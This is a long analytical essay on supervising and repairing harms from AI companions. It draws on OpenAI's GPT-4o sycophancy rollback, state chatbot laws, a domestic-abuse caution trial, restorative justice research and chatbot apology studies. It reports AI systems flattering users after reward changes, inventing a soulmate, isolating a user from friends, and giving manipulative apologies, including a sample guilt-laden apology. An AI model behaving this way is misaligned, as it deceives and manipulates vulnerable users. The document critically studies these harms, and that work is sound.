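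So a provider can find and undo a harmful change in under a week, even in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. The causes are less reassuring, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

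Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The company launched it, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch. Users in the trial approved of a model that was bad for some of them. Anyone supervising a companion should consider that a harmed user who says she is happy with it may be making the same mistake.

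The rollback did not help Small, who went to the bookshop on 24 May, almost four weeks after OpenAI had restored the earlier model. Her past conversations were presumably still in her account, and OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. A change made for all users can fail to help the person who most needs it, and to help Small, somebody would have had to look at her account.

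### Who can keep watch

Provider staff are in the best position to supervise the chat, because they have the logs and can change the system. But they also work for the company that earns money from it.

A parent can notice things that don't appear in chat logs, such as whether a teenager still sees friends. But most adults have no guardian, and a relative or partner who can read someone's private chats may use what they read to control that person. Clinicians can ask about sleep, friends and medication without reading the chats, and their duty is to the patient. However, they are in short supply, and they learn only what the patient tells them.

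Outside auditors can test a companion with scripted conversations, without reading users' real ones. They can learn how the system usually behaves, but not what it said to a particular user. Some developers also inspect the reasoning a model writes out before it replies, but this check is becoming less reliable as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

Supervision will probably take more than one person. The provider has to make the changes, someone independent should test them, and someone who sees the user regularly should ask how she is doing.

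### Teenagers and the new state laws

Character.AI supervised teenagers' open-ended chats under increasingly strict conditions until it ended them. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced measures to block sexual dialogue with minors in October 2024, on the day the family of a boy who had died sued it. A year later, it told Fortune (2025) that it was limiting under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and would keep lowering the limit until such chat ended by 25 November. It also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other things to do with the characters, such as making videos and stories.

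By then people were worried about teenagers' emotional bonds with the characters as well as sexual dialogue, and blocking the dialogue does little to address the bonds. Even the gradual ending carried risks. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at Berkeley had warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when the chats stopped, and had asked the state to issue a public announcement. The company said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

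State lawmakers have mostly preferred conditions to bans. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companies from offering minors any AI companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges with them, according to a California Assembly analysis. He signed a milder bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her at least every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

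The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates California's law as the most limited of the three West Coast laws and Washington's as the most prescriptive. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to addressing the behaviour that Chen and Hiniker recorded. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating distress or guilt when a minor wants to leave. They must do the same for outputs designed to isolate minors from family or friends, encouragement to keep things from their parents, and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. These protections do not cover adults, who get reminders that the companion is artificial, a ban on its claiming to be human, and a self-harm protocol. Oregon's law, which takes effect the same day, requires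 companions to interrupt a conversation with a crisis referral when they detect suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed another law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him advice on it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), about a dozen states had companion chatbot laws by mid-2026.

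These laws regulate products and help a harmed user only indirectly. Neither Senate Bill 243 nor the Washington law requires an operator to examine a particular relationship after it has harmed the user, set conditions for it, or check later whether those conditions worked. The alert to parents is the closest they come to such supervision, because it brings in another person at the moment of danger.

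### Borrowing from family law

Huntington, who teaches law at Columbia University, argues that regulators can learn from family law. The state takes an interest in close relationships because people need attachments and attachment leaves them open to abuse. Family law also deals with unequal power. When the state stays out of an unequal relationship, it leaves control with the stronger side, which here is the company.

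She proposes a range of measures, from light to strict. Warning labels and pop-up crisis information might be enough for adults. For minors, she considers age limits and designs that make a chatbot seem less human. She would also require companies to meet standards before selling a companion as therapy, such as having evidence that it works and keeping it out of romantic exchanges. Tennessee has taken a small step in this direction with a law that bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

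Child protection law seems to be the best precedent for supervision, but the comparison is weak. The state may remove a child from a parent only if the child faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm, because the bond between them matters too. By that standard, supervision would be tried before ending the relationship in nearly every case. But a child needs a parent and a parent has rights, whereas an AI companion has no claim to keep its user. AI companions also mostly do emotional harm, so a test of physical danger would leave almost all of them in place.

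The civil law on violence between partners is a better guide for adults. Huntington notes that it lets the survivor decide whether to seek protection and when that protection should end, and an adult user could have the same control over supervision. Huntington also notes that only a minority of American states explicitly regulate emotional abuse, partly because it is hard to define and happens in private without a record. Emotional abuse by an AI companion is no easier to define, but the company usually has a transcript of the conversations.

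Huntington does not claim that family law transfers directly to AI companions, and she notes that it does not regulate friendship. Her proposal explains why the state might supervise AI companions and how strict that supervision could be for different users, but it cannot show whether supervision works.

### Conditions without a meeting: the Hampshire trial

Some human evidence on that comes from a police trial in the south of England. Between September 2012 and November 2015, police in and around Southampton made 4,768 arrests for domestic abuse and enrolled 293 of the men in the CARA (Cautioning and Relationship Abuse) trial. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing the Harm of Intimate Partner Violence*, describe twelve rules for choosing them. Among other things, the man had to be an adult whom police had not assessed as high risk, with no caution or conviction for violence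 in the previous two years, and unless the evidence was overwhelming, he had to have admitted the offence. Police asked the victim for her consent, usually by telephone, and excluded cases in which she said a caution would put her at significant risk.

All the men were to receive a conditional caution. They would avoid court if they stayed out of trouble for four months, and otherwise face prosecution for both the original offence and the new one. A computer randomly assigned 154 of them to an extra condition, two five-hour workshops held on Saturdays four weeks apart. Facilitators from the Hampton Trust, a charity, worked with the men in small groups. They treated the men with respect while condemning what they had done, and tried to draw out each man's own reasons for changing. The victims did not attend. When the scheme's designers consulted victims of domestic abuse, many said they wanted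 somebody to talk to their partner about his behaviour, according to The Productivity Institute's *Criminal justice* (2026).

The researchers measured harm by adding up the prison time that English guidelines recommend as a starting point for each new offence. Over the following year, men in the workshop group averaged 8.4 days for new domestic abuse offences, 27% less than the control group's 11.6 days. The control group's average was 38% higher than the workshop group's, which the Productivity Institute mistakenly describes as a 38% drop. In the workshop group, 13% of men had a new domestic abuse charge, compared with 20% in the control group. This was an intention-to-treat analysis, so men assigned to the workshops counted in the workshop group even if they skipped them.

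The result is encouraging, but the effect was much weaker in the second half of the trial. Harm was 72% lower in the workshop group among the first 146 men and 21% lower among the rest, and the second difference could easily be chance. The researchers relied on police records, which miss whatever a victim doesn't report, and they don't know why 1,076 other cases that might have qualified never entered the trial. Twenty-two men in the workshop group broke their conditions, compared with nine in the control group, but nine of the 22 had only missed a workshop. The other 13 had a new arrest or charge during the four months, compared with nine in the control group, so the workshop group seems to have done no better while the conditions were in force. But these numbers are small, and the benefit may have taken time to appear.

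CARA also can't show that supervision is safer than separation. Men in both groups faced the threat of prosecution, so the trial measured the effect of adding workshops to that threat. Strang and colleagues do not report how many couples were still together.

The scheme gives some support to the idea that an outside body can set conditions, address the cause of the harm and spare the harmed person a meeting. Its selection rules also apply well to AI systems. Supervision is for milder cases, and the harmed person should be able to refuse it. The workshops have no obvious counterpart because they relied on a man's ability to reflect on what he had done and to fear a court, and nobody should assume that a companion character can do either. The provider has to make the changes, so any threat has to matter to the provider.

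### A companion that kept a user from her friends

An invented case can illustrate how supervision might work. For two months, an AI companion has been telling a woman that her friends only call when they want something, and it acts sulky when she goes out. She has stopped going to a weekly dinner. She wants to keep the companion because talking to it helps her sleep.

The provider removes the possessive wording from the character's instructions. The user reviews the stored memories and deletes those that disparage her friends. For four weeks, the companion sends no notifications and the chat closes after an hour of use each day. The provider doesn't charge her during that time, so it gains less from keeping her as a user. A filter flags any reply that criticises her friends or objects to her plans. She picks a counsellor whom the provider does not pay, and the counsellor sees only the flagged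 replies and a few lines of context. Washington's wording on isolation could serve as a first definition of a breach, although it protects only minors.

An independent tester then sends scripted messages, such as "I'm having dinner with Dana on Friday," to a copy of the companion, with her permission to use its memories. Suppose 8 of 40 replies were isolating before the changes and none were afterwards. That result doesn't rule out further isolating replies, because a companion that still gave them 7% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 40 tests (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). If she mentions her friends ten times a week, a 7% rate would mean an isolating reply about every ten days. With 300 clean tests, the rate that would have a one in twenty chance of going undetected falls to about 1%. Scripted tests take little effort, so the tester should run at least 300 and make them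 resemble the way she writes.

She also keeps a count of how often she sees a friend, because the replies could improve while she still stays at home.

The counsellor reviews the case with her after four weeks. If there has been no breach and she is going to the dinners again, they lift the time limit, keep the filter, and review the case again after three months. If the companion's replies have been acceptable but she is still alone every evening, its remarks were not the whole problem. They might then cut the hours further or discuss whether she would rather stop.

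After one confirmed isolating reply, the provider pauses the chat the same day and looks for the cause. After a second, it closes the character with a neutral farewell screen and no last conversation. If the companion threatens suicide or encourages the user to hurt herself, the relationship ends at once. She can also end it at any time without giving a reason. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but everyone should agree on them at the start, before anyone has a breach to excuse. They also need a plan for her sleep during a pause, or she may spend the first night setting up the same character somewhere else.

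### Privacy, and who supervises the provider

One objection to supervision is that somebody has to read intimate conversations, and companies have already handled such material badly. In October 2024 the companion platform Muah.ai revealed that a hacker had stolen a large database of users' chats, many of them sexually explicit, as Browning recounts. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had processed Replika users' personal data without a proper legal basis and had not clearly told them what it collected. The regulator required closer supervision as well as better privacy, telling the company to plan a way for users to report inappropriate content so that Replika would not repeat it.

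Supervision lets more people read chats that the provider usually stores already. Showing the reviewer only short excerpts reduces the intrusion, as does testing with scripted messages. But the filter still has to process every reply, and a user who knows that a counsellor may see some of them might stop confiding in the companion and could lose the benefit she stayed for. Huntington warns that companions in the home could expose poor families, whom child welfare agencies already watch closely, to more surveillance. Before she agrees to supervision, the user should know who could obtain the reviewer's notes, including a court.

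The objection that the provider ends up supervising itself is harder to answer. The provider owns the logs, writes the filter and decides what counts as a breach. An earlier draft of Senate Bill 243 required regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the law as passed does not. From July 2027, it will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean either that more users are in danger or that the company has become better at noticing them.

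In the spring, the bill that became the Adam Raine law included annual independent audits, according to a California Legislature committee analysis (2026), but Lecher's account of the signed law mentions none. On the day he signed it, Newsom also approved two bills that set standards for third-party audits of AI systems (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Such audits could catch a model that flatters everyone, but would probably miss one woman's companion speaking badly of her friends. For that, she needs a reviewer who can stop the chat without the provider's agreement. If the provider refuses to allow one, ending the relationship is probably safer.

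## The case for apology and repair

A user who leaves a harmful companion, or keeps using it under supervision, may be safe but still not know why it harmed her. ChatGPT apologized to Micky Small twice but gave her no real explanation. The chatbot could not look up why the model had invented a soulmate, and its apologies did nothing to make up for the two trips.

People who favour restorative justice start from needs like hers. According to *The Psychological Impact of Restorative Justice Practices on Victims of Crimes* (Nascimento, Andrade and de Castro Rodrigues, 2022), victims tend to need to know what happened and why, to take part in the process, to say how the crime affected them and have someone take it seriously, and to feel enough in control to put it behind them. People harassed online seem to want something similar. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025)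 cites surveys in which victims from several countries and social groups strongly favoured an apology.

Closing an account or filtering the companion's replies meets few of these needs. Punishment is not a reliable substitute either. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* covers three studies of whether harsher sentences leave victims less vengeful. Two found that they did, but the third found no difference several years after the trial.

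Wong and Rieder (2025) make the same case about algorithms in *When Algorithms Fail*. They argue that switching off a harmful system, or reversing its decisions, does not undo everything it did to people, and they call what remains the "algorithmic imprint". In the longer *After Harm*, they add that lawmakers and researchers have focused on preventing harm and given much less attention to people already harmed.

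### Repair without going back

Repairing a harm does not require resuming the relationship. Someone who accepts a burglar's apology never has to see him again. Batchelor (2022) describes a harder case in *Separating the “Deed” From the “Done-To”*, that of a woman she calls Michelle, whose father went to prison for abusing her as a child. After his release, Michelle asked a restorative justice organisation to help her talk to him. He was willing to apologise but could not explain why he had done it, and Michelle wondered how an afternoon could deal with "nearly 40 years of pain". The meeting could still have been worthwhile if she had listened to him and then never spoken to him again.

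A user of a companion app has the same choice. She can delete the app for good and still ask the provider for an explanation, a refund and a copy of her conversations. Xiao and colleagues sort responses to AI harm into four goals: acknowledging the harm, attributing responsibility, providing a remedy and making reforms. A provider can pursue all four even if the user never talks to the companion again. Reform followed 28% of the incidents they reviewed, almost twice as many as led to any remedy, so it seems that companies and governments fix systems more often than they provide a remedy to the people harmed.

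If she does want to go back, she needs some reason besides the repair to think the companion will behave differently, and probably supervision that would show whether it does.

### What victims gain from a conference

The best evidence about victims comes from ten randomised trials in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviews them for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. In each trial, the victim and the offender agreed to meet before their case was randomly assigned to have a conference or not. In Canberra the conference replaced a court case, while in London it was held in addition to one. The offender begins a conference by describing what he did. The victim and other participants then describe the harm,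 and everyone discusses how he might repair it. They usually reach an agreement, which the offender signs.

| What victims reported | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the system handled the case, Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| Satisfied, seven British trials together | 72% | 60% |
| Satisfied, Indianapolis (young offenders) | 92% | 68% |
| Received an apology, Canberra | 72% | 19% |
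| Received an apology they thought sincere, London burglary | 57% | 7% |
| Received an apology they thought sincere, London robbery | 79% | 11% |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance, Canberra violent crime | 9% | 45% |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance, London robbery | 3% | 14% |
| Expected the offender to do it to them again, Canberra | 5% | 18% |

The largest differences concern apologies, which almost 90% of the Canberra victims had said they wanted. Victims rarely receive one through the courts. In the London burglary trial, 96% of victims in the conference group received an apology, but about four in ten of those who did so did not think it sincere.

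Money mattered less than one might expect. Few victims in either Canberra group received any, and some accepted work from the offender instead.

These are intention-to-treat figures, so they include victims whose conference never took place. Those victims were among the most dissatisfied, because someone had told them to expect a meeting. In Canberra, conferences raised the share of victims who were satisfied but barely changed the share who were dissatisfied, which was 20% in the conference group and 21% in the court group. A provider that promises a harmed user an explanation and then sends nothing could well leave her angrier than if it had never offered one.

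The evidence on trauma is weaker. Some victims in the London trials completed a standard questionnaire on post-traumatic stress soon after their case ended and again six months later. Both times, the conference group had fewer symptoms, by about a third of a standard deviation. If conferences had no effect, differences at least that large would occur about seven times in a hundred. Also, nobody had measured the victims' symptoms before the trial began. Strang and colleagues think a benefit is likely, which seems fair, but it would be wrong to promise one.

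In London, researchers interviewed a victim in 59% of the conference cases but only 42% of the others. This difference could also bias the comparison, in either direction, if satisfied or angry victims were more willing to talk.

Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider but weaker set of studies, which includes mediation between victim and offender as well as conferences. Across 13 tests, the average effect on victims' satisfaction was +0.19, where zero means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.30. Twelve of the 13 results were positive. Only three tests assigned people at random, and those averaged 0.14, though with so few tests the difference from 0.19 means little. Many of the others compared participants with people who had turned the programme down, who may have been more upset to begin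 with or trusted the system less.

Nascimento and colleagues went beyond satisfaction and looked at 35 studies of victims' psychological state. They report that victims had fewer symptoms of trauma, that emotions such as fear and anger changed, that victims saw the offender differently, and that some of the benefits lasted. But 18 of the studies were purely qualitative, which can show how a meeting helped someone but not how often meetings help. Every victim had also chosen to take part. Earlier researchers had found that dissatisfied victims often complained that the offender's remorse did not seem entirely sincere.

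Bad experiences may be more common than the literature suggests. Batchelor points out that victims who regret a meeting may not want to discuss it with a researcher, and that organisations may not refer cases that would embarrass them. Some theorists define a process as restorative only if the victim feels restored, and by that definition restorative justice can never fail. Batchelor tried to avoid undercounting bad experiences by recruiting victims before the process began and interviewing them before and after it where she could. Several of her 40 interviewees felt stronger because they had been willing to take the risk, whether or not they communicated with the offender.

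All of this evidence comes from people who were willing to hear from whoever had harmed them, so it doesn't support sending an apology to a user who has asked the company to leave her alone.

It is also unclear which part of a conference produces the benefit, because the trials compared whole conferences with ordinary justice. Strang and colleagues lean towards a theory that attributes the benefit mainly to the intense emotion of people meeting in one room, but nobody has tested it against its rivals. If the theory is right, a letter from a company would achieve much less than a conference, however well written. If victims benefit mainly from an explanation, an acknowledgement and some control, more of the benefit should carry over to AI companions.

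### The parts of an apology

The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists its twelve features. The apology states the facts, names each harm instead of hiding a large one behind a small one, and identifies the moral principles, shared by both sides, that made the act wrong. The person apologising accepts responsibility and is the right person to do so. She addresses the victim directly, treats him as a moral agent, and unconditionally regrets what she did. She commits to making amends and not repeating the act. She means the apology and feels an appropriate emotion, such as guilt or sorrow.

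Smith treats the twelve as a benchmark for measuring actual apologies and does not require an apology to meet them all. Rote apologies, such as a recorded message apologizing for a delay to callers on hold, rank lowest.

ChatGPT's confession to Small after the bookshop does surprisingly well on the first few features of an apology. ChatGPT gives the correct number of trips, accepts the blame and identifies whom it hurt. But it offers no amends and makes no credible commitment.

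Those missing parts may matter most. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues asked 300 people in three experiments to read accounts of powerful people who had done something prejudiced, such as a famous musician who underpaid the one technician of colour on her staff. The musician apologised in some versions, made amends in others, and did both or neither in the rest. To make amends, she paid the technician a bonus for his lost wages, corrected his salary and checked whether anyone else on her team had the same problem. Apologies and amends each improved readers' opinion of the response, but amends improved it more, and in some cases adding an apology to amends made no difference.

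The readers were judging other people's injuries, and none of the offenders was a chatbot. But a company is also a powerful offender, and the musician's three steps of compensating the person, correcting the cause and looking for others with the same problem would suit it well.

### Which apology people prefer from a chatbot

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to different apologies from a chatbot. They preregistered their method and analysis, and analysed answers from 162 people recruited online. Participants watched a fictional user talk to a chatbot that made one of three errors. In the first, the user said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She then asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the second, it cited a research article that did not exist. In the third,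 it gave the wrong time for a reservation because it had overlooked a time zone.

Each time, participants chose between two of three apologies. The rote one was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as bias in the training data, and the empathic one added a sentence about how the mistake might have affected Alice. The same correction followed all three.

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies, then empathic ones, then rote ones (a bare "I'm sorry"). This order was clearest for the wrong reservation time. For the biased career advice, the empathic apology beat both others, and the explanatory one did no better than the rote one. Some participants felt the chatbot was blaming its training data. For the invented article, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. People who chose a rote apology mostly liked it for being short.

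The experiment is well designed for studying everyday mistakes, but it offers little guidance on manipulation, which the researchers did not intend it to address. They chose errors that fitted inside a single reply, that a user could plausibly notice, and that the chatbot could correct. This excluded flattery and replies that bait the user into a trap. In every version, Alice spotted the problem and ended by thanking the chatbot. Manipulation usually builds up over many messages, and the user may not recognise it until long afterwards, if at all. Correcting a fact also cannot restore the evening Small lost on the beach.

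A warm apology may continue the same behavior when a companion has used affection to keep someone from her friends, though it is harmless after a minor error such as giving the wrong time. Ashktorab and colleagues also found that participants who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Companion users presumably enjoy such small talk, so a provider that asked them which apology they liked best might well end up with the one most likely to draw them back in.

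The reaction to the biased career advice is more useful. An explanation can sound like an excuse unless somebody also accepts the blame, and probably even more so when the harm is worse than bad advice.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz helped run that experiment, but they argue that chatbots cannot really apologise. Their first argument is that saying "I apologise" is an act, like an umpire calling a player out, and that to perform it the speaker must believe that she herself did wrong and intend to own up to it. In their view, a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions. Even if it had beliefs about the world, they think it would have none about itself, because it uses the word "I" only in imitation of the people who wrote its training text.

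They then ask whether users could pretend. Pretending is often useful with factual statements. If a chatbot produces a train time, a user can treat it as though somebody had told her, and she may catch her train. But if she pretends that its apology is sincere, she only adds to a fantasy about the chatbot and learns nothing about the world.

Their last argument is moral. An apology repairs a relationship because both sides recognise each other as responsible, and because the offender can decide to change. They say chatbots cannot make plans or sustain a long relationship, and that many retain nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Chatbots also apologise to anyone who complains. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before asking what the question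 had been.

The premise about memory has become one of the weaker ones. Magnus and colleagues knew that some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations, and companion apps now do so routinely. The premise that AI systems cannot plan is also doubtful, because they now plan and carry out long tasks. But a system can remember an offence without reforming. ChatGPT, for example, still sent Small to the bookshop even though it could apparently remember the beach.

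Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Magnus and colleagues themselves cite two, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have something like beliefs. The argument about the word "I" shows that copying the word is not enough to give a system beliefs about itself, but it leaves open whether a system could acquire them in some other way.

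A researcher could easily test the premise that companions apologise indiscriminately by accusing one of twenty things it did and twenty it did not do, then counting the apologies. If it apologised equally often for both, its apologies would carry no information about whether it was at fault. Magnus and colleagues accept that a better system might apologise only when it was at fault, and more fully when the harm was worse, and that such apologies could be useful even though the system felt nothing.

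A more practical objection applies whatever one thinks about machine minds. A character can promise never to do something again, but keeping that promise depends on people who could change the model or its instructions, and the character has no authority over them.

That is also where the reply to Magnus and colleagues is strongest. If a train company refunds a fare and repairs the signal that caused the delay, passengers are better off whether or not anyone at the company feels guilty. A harmed user can similarly benefit from an accurate account of what happened and a commitment that somebody keeps. Magnus and colleagues nearly agree, since they say a chatbot could usefully give a credible sign that it will avoid similar errors. In the Canadian review, offenders in restorative programmes were also more likely to complete the restitution they had agreed to, with an average effect of +0.33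 over eight tests. A victim can check whether an offender has paid much more easily than whether he is sorry.

The reply has a limit because victims care about sincerity, as the burglary trial showed, and some users will feel cheated without remorse. A provider can supply the parts of an apology that do not depend on the character's feelings and have a human member of staff say sorry, but having the character act out remorse would not solve the problem.

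### Users who try to repair the relationship themselves

Users now often do the work of repair alone. *Minion* (Fan, Su and colleagues, 2024) collected 146 public complaints about AI companions, in English and Chinese, from six social media platforms, leaving out arguments that users had enjoyed as part of a story. The largest group, 37 posts, often described discrimination, as when a companion told a lesbian user that it would be better if she tried being bisexual. Other companions were contemptuous, controlling or indifferent to an injury. People swapped advice in these posts on how to handle a companion, including how to steer it towards an apology.

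The researchers then built Minion, a browser extension with a help button. When a user pressed it during an argument with a companion, GPT-4o drafted four possible replies, which might include a compromise, an appeal to rules, a lecture or a threat to leave. Over a week, 22 experienced users tried it on Character.AI and a similar app, Talkie. They argued with 40 characters the researchers had based on the complaints. One task was to get a boyfriend character to accept the user's short skirt and apologise for his remarks about it. The researchers suggested counting a conflict as resolved if the companion changed its behaviour, apologised and showed respect for the user's values, and if the user had not given up those values to please it.

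By that standard, participants resolved 258 of 274 conflicts, or 94%. Fan and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as proof that Minion works. Participants earned $2 a task, were instructed to win an apology, and judged the result themselves. Nobody checked whether the companion behaved better the next day. The case of Chen and Hiniker's interviewee, whose companion apologised and then continued the same behaviour, would have counted as a success if the conversation had ended after the apology.

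Conversations averaged about 24 turns, half of them from the user, and the longest had 81. Some participants found the suggestions a relief, and one said that arguing with companions had previously exhausted her. But several prevailed by methods that few people would recommend in a human relationship. One woman would threaten a boyfriend character with a breakup, then turn affectionate once he backed down. Another participant invented evidence of a character's crimes. A third said the tasks made her feel like "a manipulative person". An apology may mean little to someone who had to threaten or trick a companion into giving it.

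The 16 failures are more informative than the successes. In ten, the character would not give up an extreme prejudice or its wish to control the user. In three, the character's replies broke down, in one case into the same phrases over and over. In two, the platform blocked the character's replies mid-argument, which frustrated users who still hoped for an acknowledgement. In the last, the user gave up when the character admitted to cheating, because she saw no point in staying with him.

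Arguing with a character that someone wrote to despise poor people will not change its instructions, though the provider could change them. Fan and colleagues conclude that tools like theirs should only supplement what the platform does, because otherwise upset and attached users will end up doing the company's safety work, and everyone will come to see that as normal. They want some harms to trigger the platform's own safeguards, and support tools to show users how to leave or find human help as well as how to keep negotiating.

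### Two messages about the same incident

Take again the invented case of the companion that kept a woman from her friends. A poor apology might come from the character, in the chat, late in the evening:

> I'm so, so sorry. I hate that I hurt you. I only said those things about your friends because I was terrified of losing you. I've changed, and I promise I'll never do it again. Can you forgive me? It's been so lonely here without you.

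Fear of losing her is an invented cause, and it makes the harm look like proof of love, though many people would find this apology touching. The promise is empty because nobody has changed anything. The last two sentences put the same pressure on her as before, because she now has to comfort the companion or feel she has abandoned it.

A better message would come from the provider, by email, with the name of a member of staff at the bottom:

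> Between 3 March and 2 May, your companion sent you 41 messages that criticised your friends or objected to your seeing them. You told us that you stopped going to a weekly dinner during that time. We are responsible for those messages, and I am sorry. The two causes we found were instructions that described the character as possessive and four notes, saved by the app, saying that your friends let you down. On 6 May we removed that wording from the instructions for your companion and every other character that had it. You can delete the notes yourself or ask us to do it. An outside tester then sent 300 messages about seeing friends to a copy of your companion, without the notes. None of the replies criticised the friends, but the test could have missed a problem that occurs about once in every hundred replies. You can read the old and new instructions, the notes and all 300 replies on your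 account page. If it happens again and you press "Report", a member of staff will pause the chat the same day. We have refunded your subscription for March, April and May. You can download all your conversations, whether or not you keep your account. You do not need to answer this email or use the companion again. If we have got something wrong, or if something else would help, you can reach me on the number below.

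This version is longer and less moving, but it covers most of Smith's list, including the facts, the harm, responsibility, amends and a commitment. The person expressing sorrow is capable of feeling it. It also describes what the test could have missed. The user can check the change without restarting the relationship, and the email contains no request for forgiveness or anything else.

Nobody has tried either message on harmed users, and the better one would do more harm than good if any of it were untrue. The company also chose the amends it offers, a weakness that rewording can't fix. Restorative justice gives the harmed person a say in the amends, so someone should talk to her before sending anything. She may care less about three months' subscription than about a letter she can show to the friends she stopped seeing.

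## Whether a harmed user can freely agree

Before anyone discusses amends with a harmed user, somebody has to ask whether she wants that discussion. Her answer means little unless she is equally free to say yes or no. That freedom is hard to ensure when she relies on the AI companion, and harder when the companion has influenced how she sees what happened.

How much protection a user's decision needs also depends on what she is agreeing to. Resuming the relationship risks putting her through the harm again, so that decision needs more protection than agreeing to read an apology from the provider, which may be briefly unpleasant.

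### What European rules require

Article 12 of the EU's Victims' Rights Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2012/29/EU*, 2012) allows restorative justice only if it is in the victim's interest and she has given "free and informed consent, which may be withdrawn at any time". Before agreeing, she must receive full and unbiased information about the process, its possible outcomes, and how someone will check that the offender keeps any agreement. The offender must already have acknowledged the basic facts.

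The Council of Europe's non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8* (2018) goes further in protecting participants from pressure. The facilitator must explain both sides' rights, how to complain, and the possible consequences of taking part, including any effect on a later court case. Nobody may use "unfair means" to persuade a person to take part, and the process cannot go ahead with someone who cannot understand what it means. The facilitator should keep either side from dominating and stop the process if anyone's safety requires it.

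A victim can hardly consent freely without a real alternative, though neither text states outright that she must have one. If a burglary victim can get an explanation only by meeting the burglar, her need for it pressures her to agree to the meeting.

The Council of the European Union adopted a revised Victims’ Rights Directive on 8 June 2026, according to the European Judicial Network's *Revised Victims’ Rights Directive adopted* (2026). The revision leaves Article 12 unchanged, although the European Forum for Restorative Justice's *Feedback to the European Commission proposed revision of the Victims’ Rights Directive* (2023) had called the original proposal a missed opportunity to improve the rules on restorative justice.

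Article 22, as revised by the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2012/29/EU* (2026), has more bearing on companions. It requires trained staff to assess each victim's need for support and protection, with particular attention to anyone whose "relationship to and dependence on the offender" makes her especially vulnerable. Staff must also involve the victim closely, take her wishes into account and review the assessment as her situation changes. So the law treats dependence as a reason to take more care over a victim's choices, but still leaves them to her.

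All these rules concern victims of crime, and much of the harm AI companions do is not criminal. A provider could still follow them voluntarily. Before the user agreed to anything, it would tell her what went wrong, who will read her chats and whether accepting a refund affects her right to sue. It would not offer users a free month for coming back.

### Who said yes in the conferencing trials

Consent also limits who the evidence on conferences covers. In the ten trials behind the results on apologies and satisfaction, victims and offenders had already agreed to a conference and accepted that random assignment would decide whether they got one.

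Sherman and colleagues excluded two earlier experiments in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, that assigned cases before asking for consent rather than after. In those experiments, more than half of the cases assigned to a conference did not go through as assigned.

Suppose that 40% of offenders normally commit another crime, and that a conference reduces this to 30%. If only 45 of 100 offenders assigned to a conference have one, the rate for the whole group is 35.5% (0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 40%), so a ten-point benefit looks like one of 4.5 points. The researchers could compare only those 45 with the control group, but people who agree to a conference may differ from those who refuse. For example, they may be sorrier and less likely to reoffend anyway. Asking people whether they agree to a conference before assigning them to groups avoids this problem, because everyone in both groups has already said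 yes.

But the results then apply only to people who agree to take part. Sherman and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to test a policy of offering conferences to willing victims and offenders. They also excluded a trial of "Circles of Peace", a restorative programme for domestic violence, partly because it did not require victims' consent. The pooled results therefore can't predict how a user would react to a repair process she agreed to only because the companion begged her.

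### When the offender is a partner

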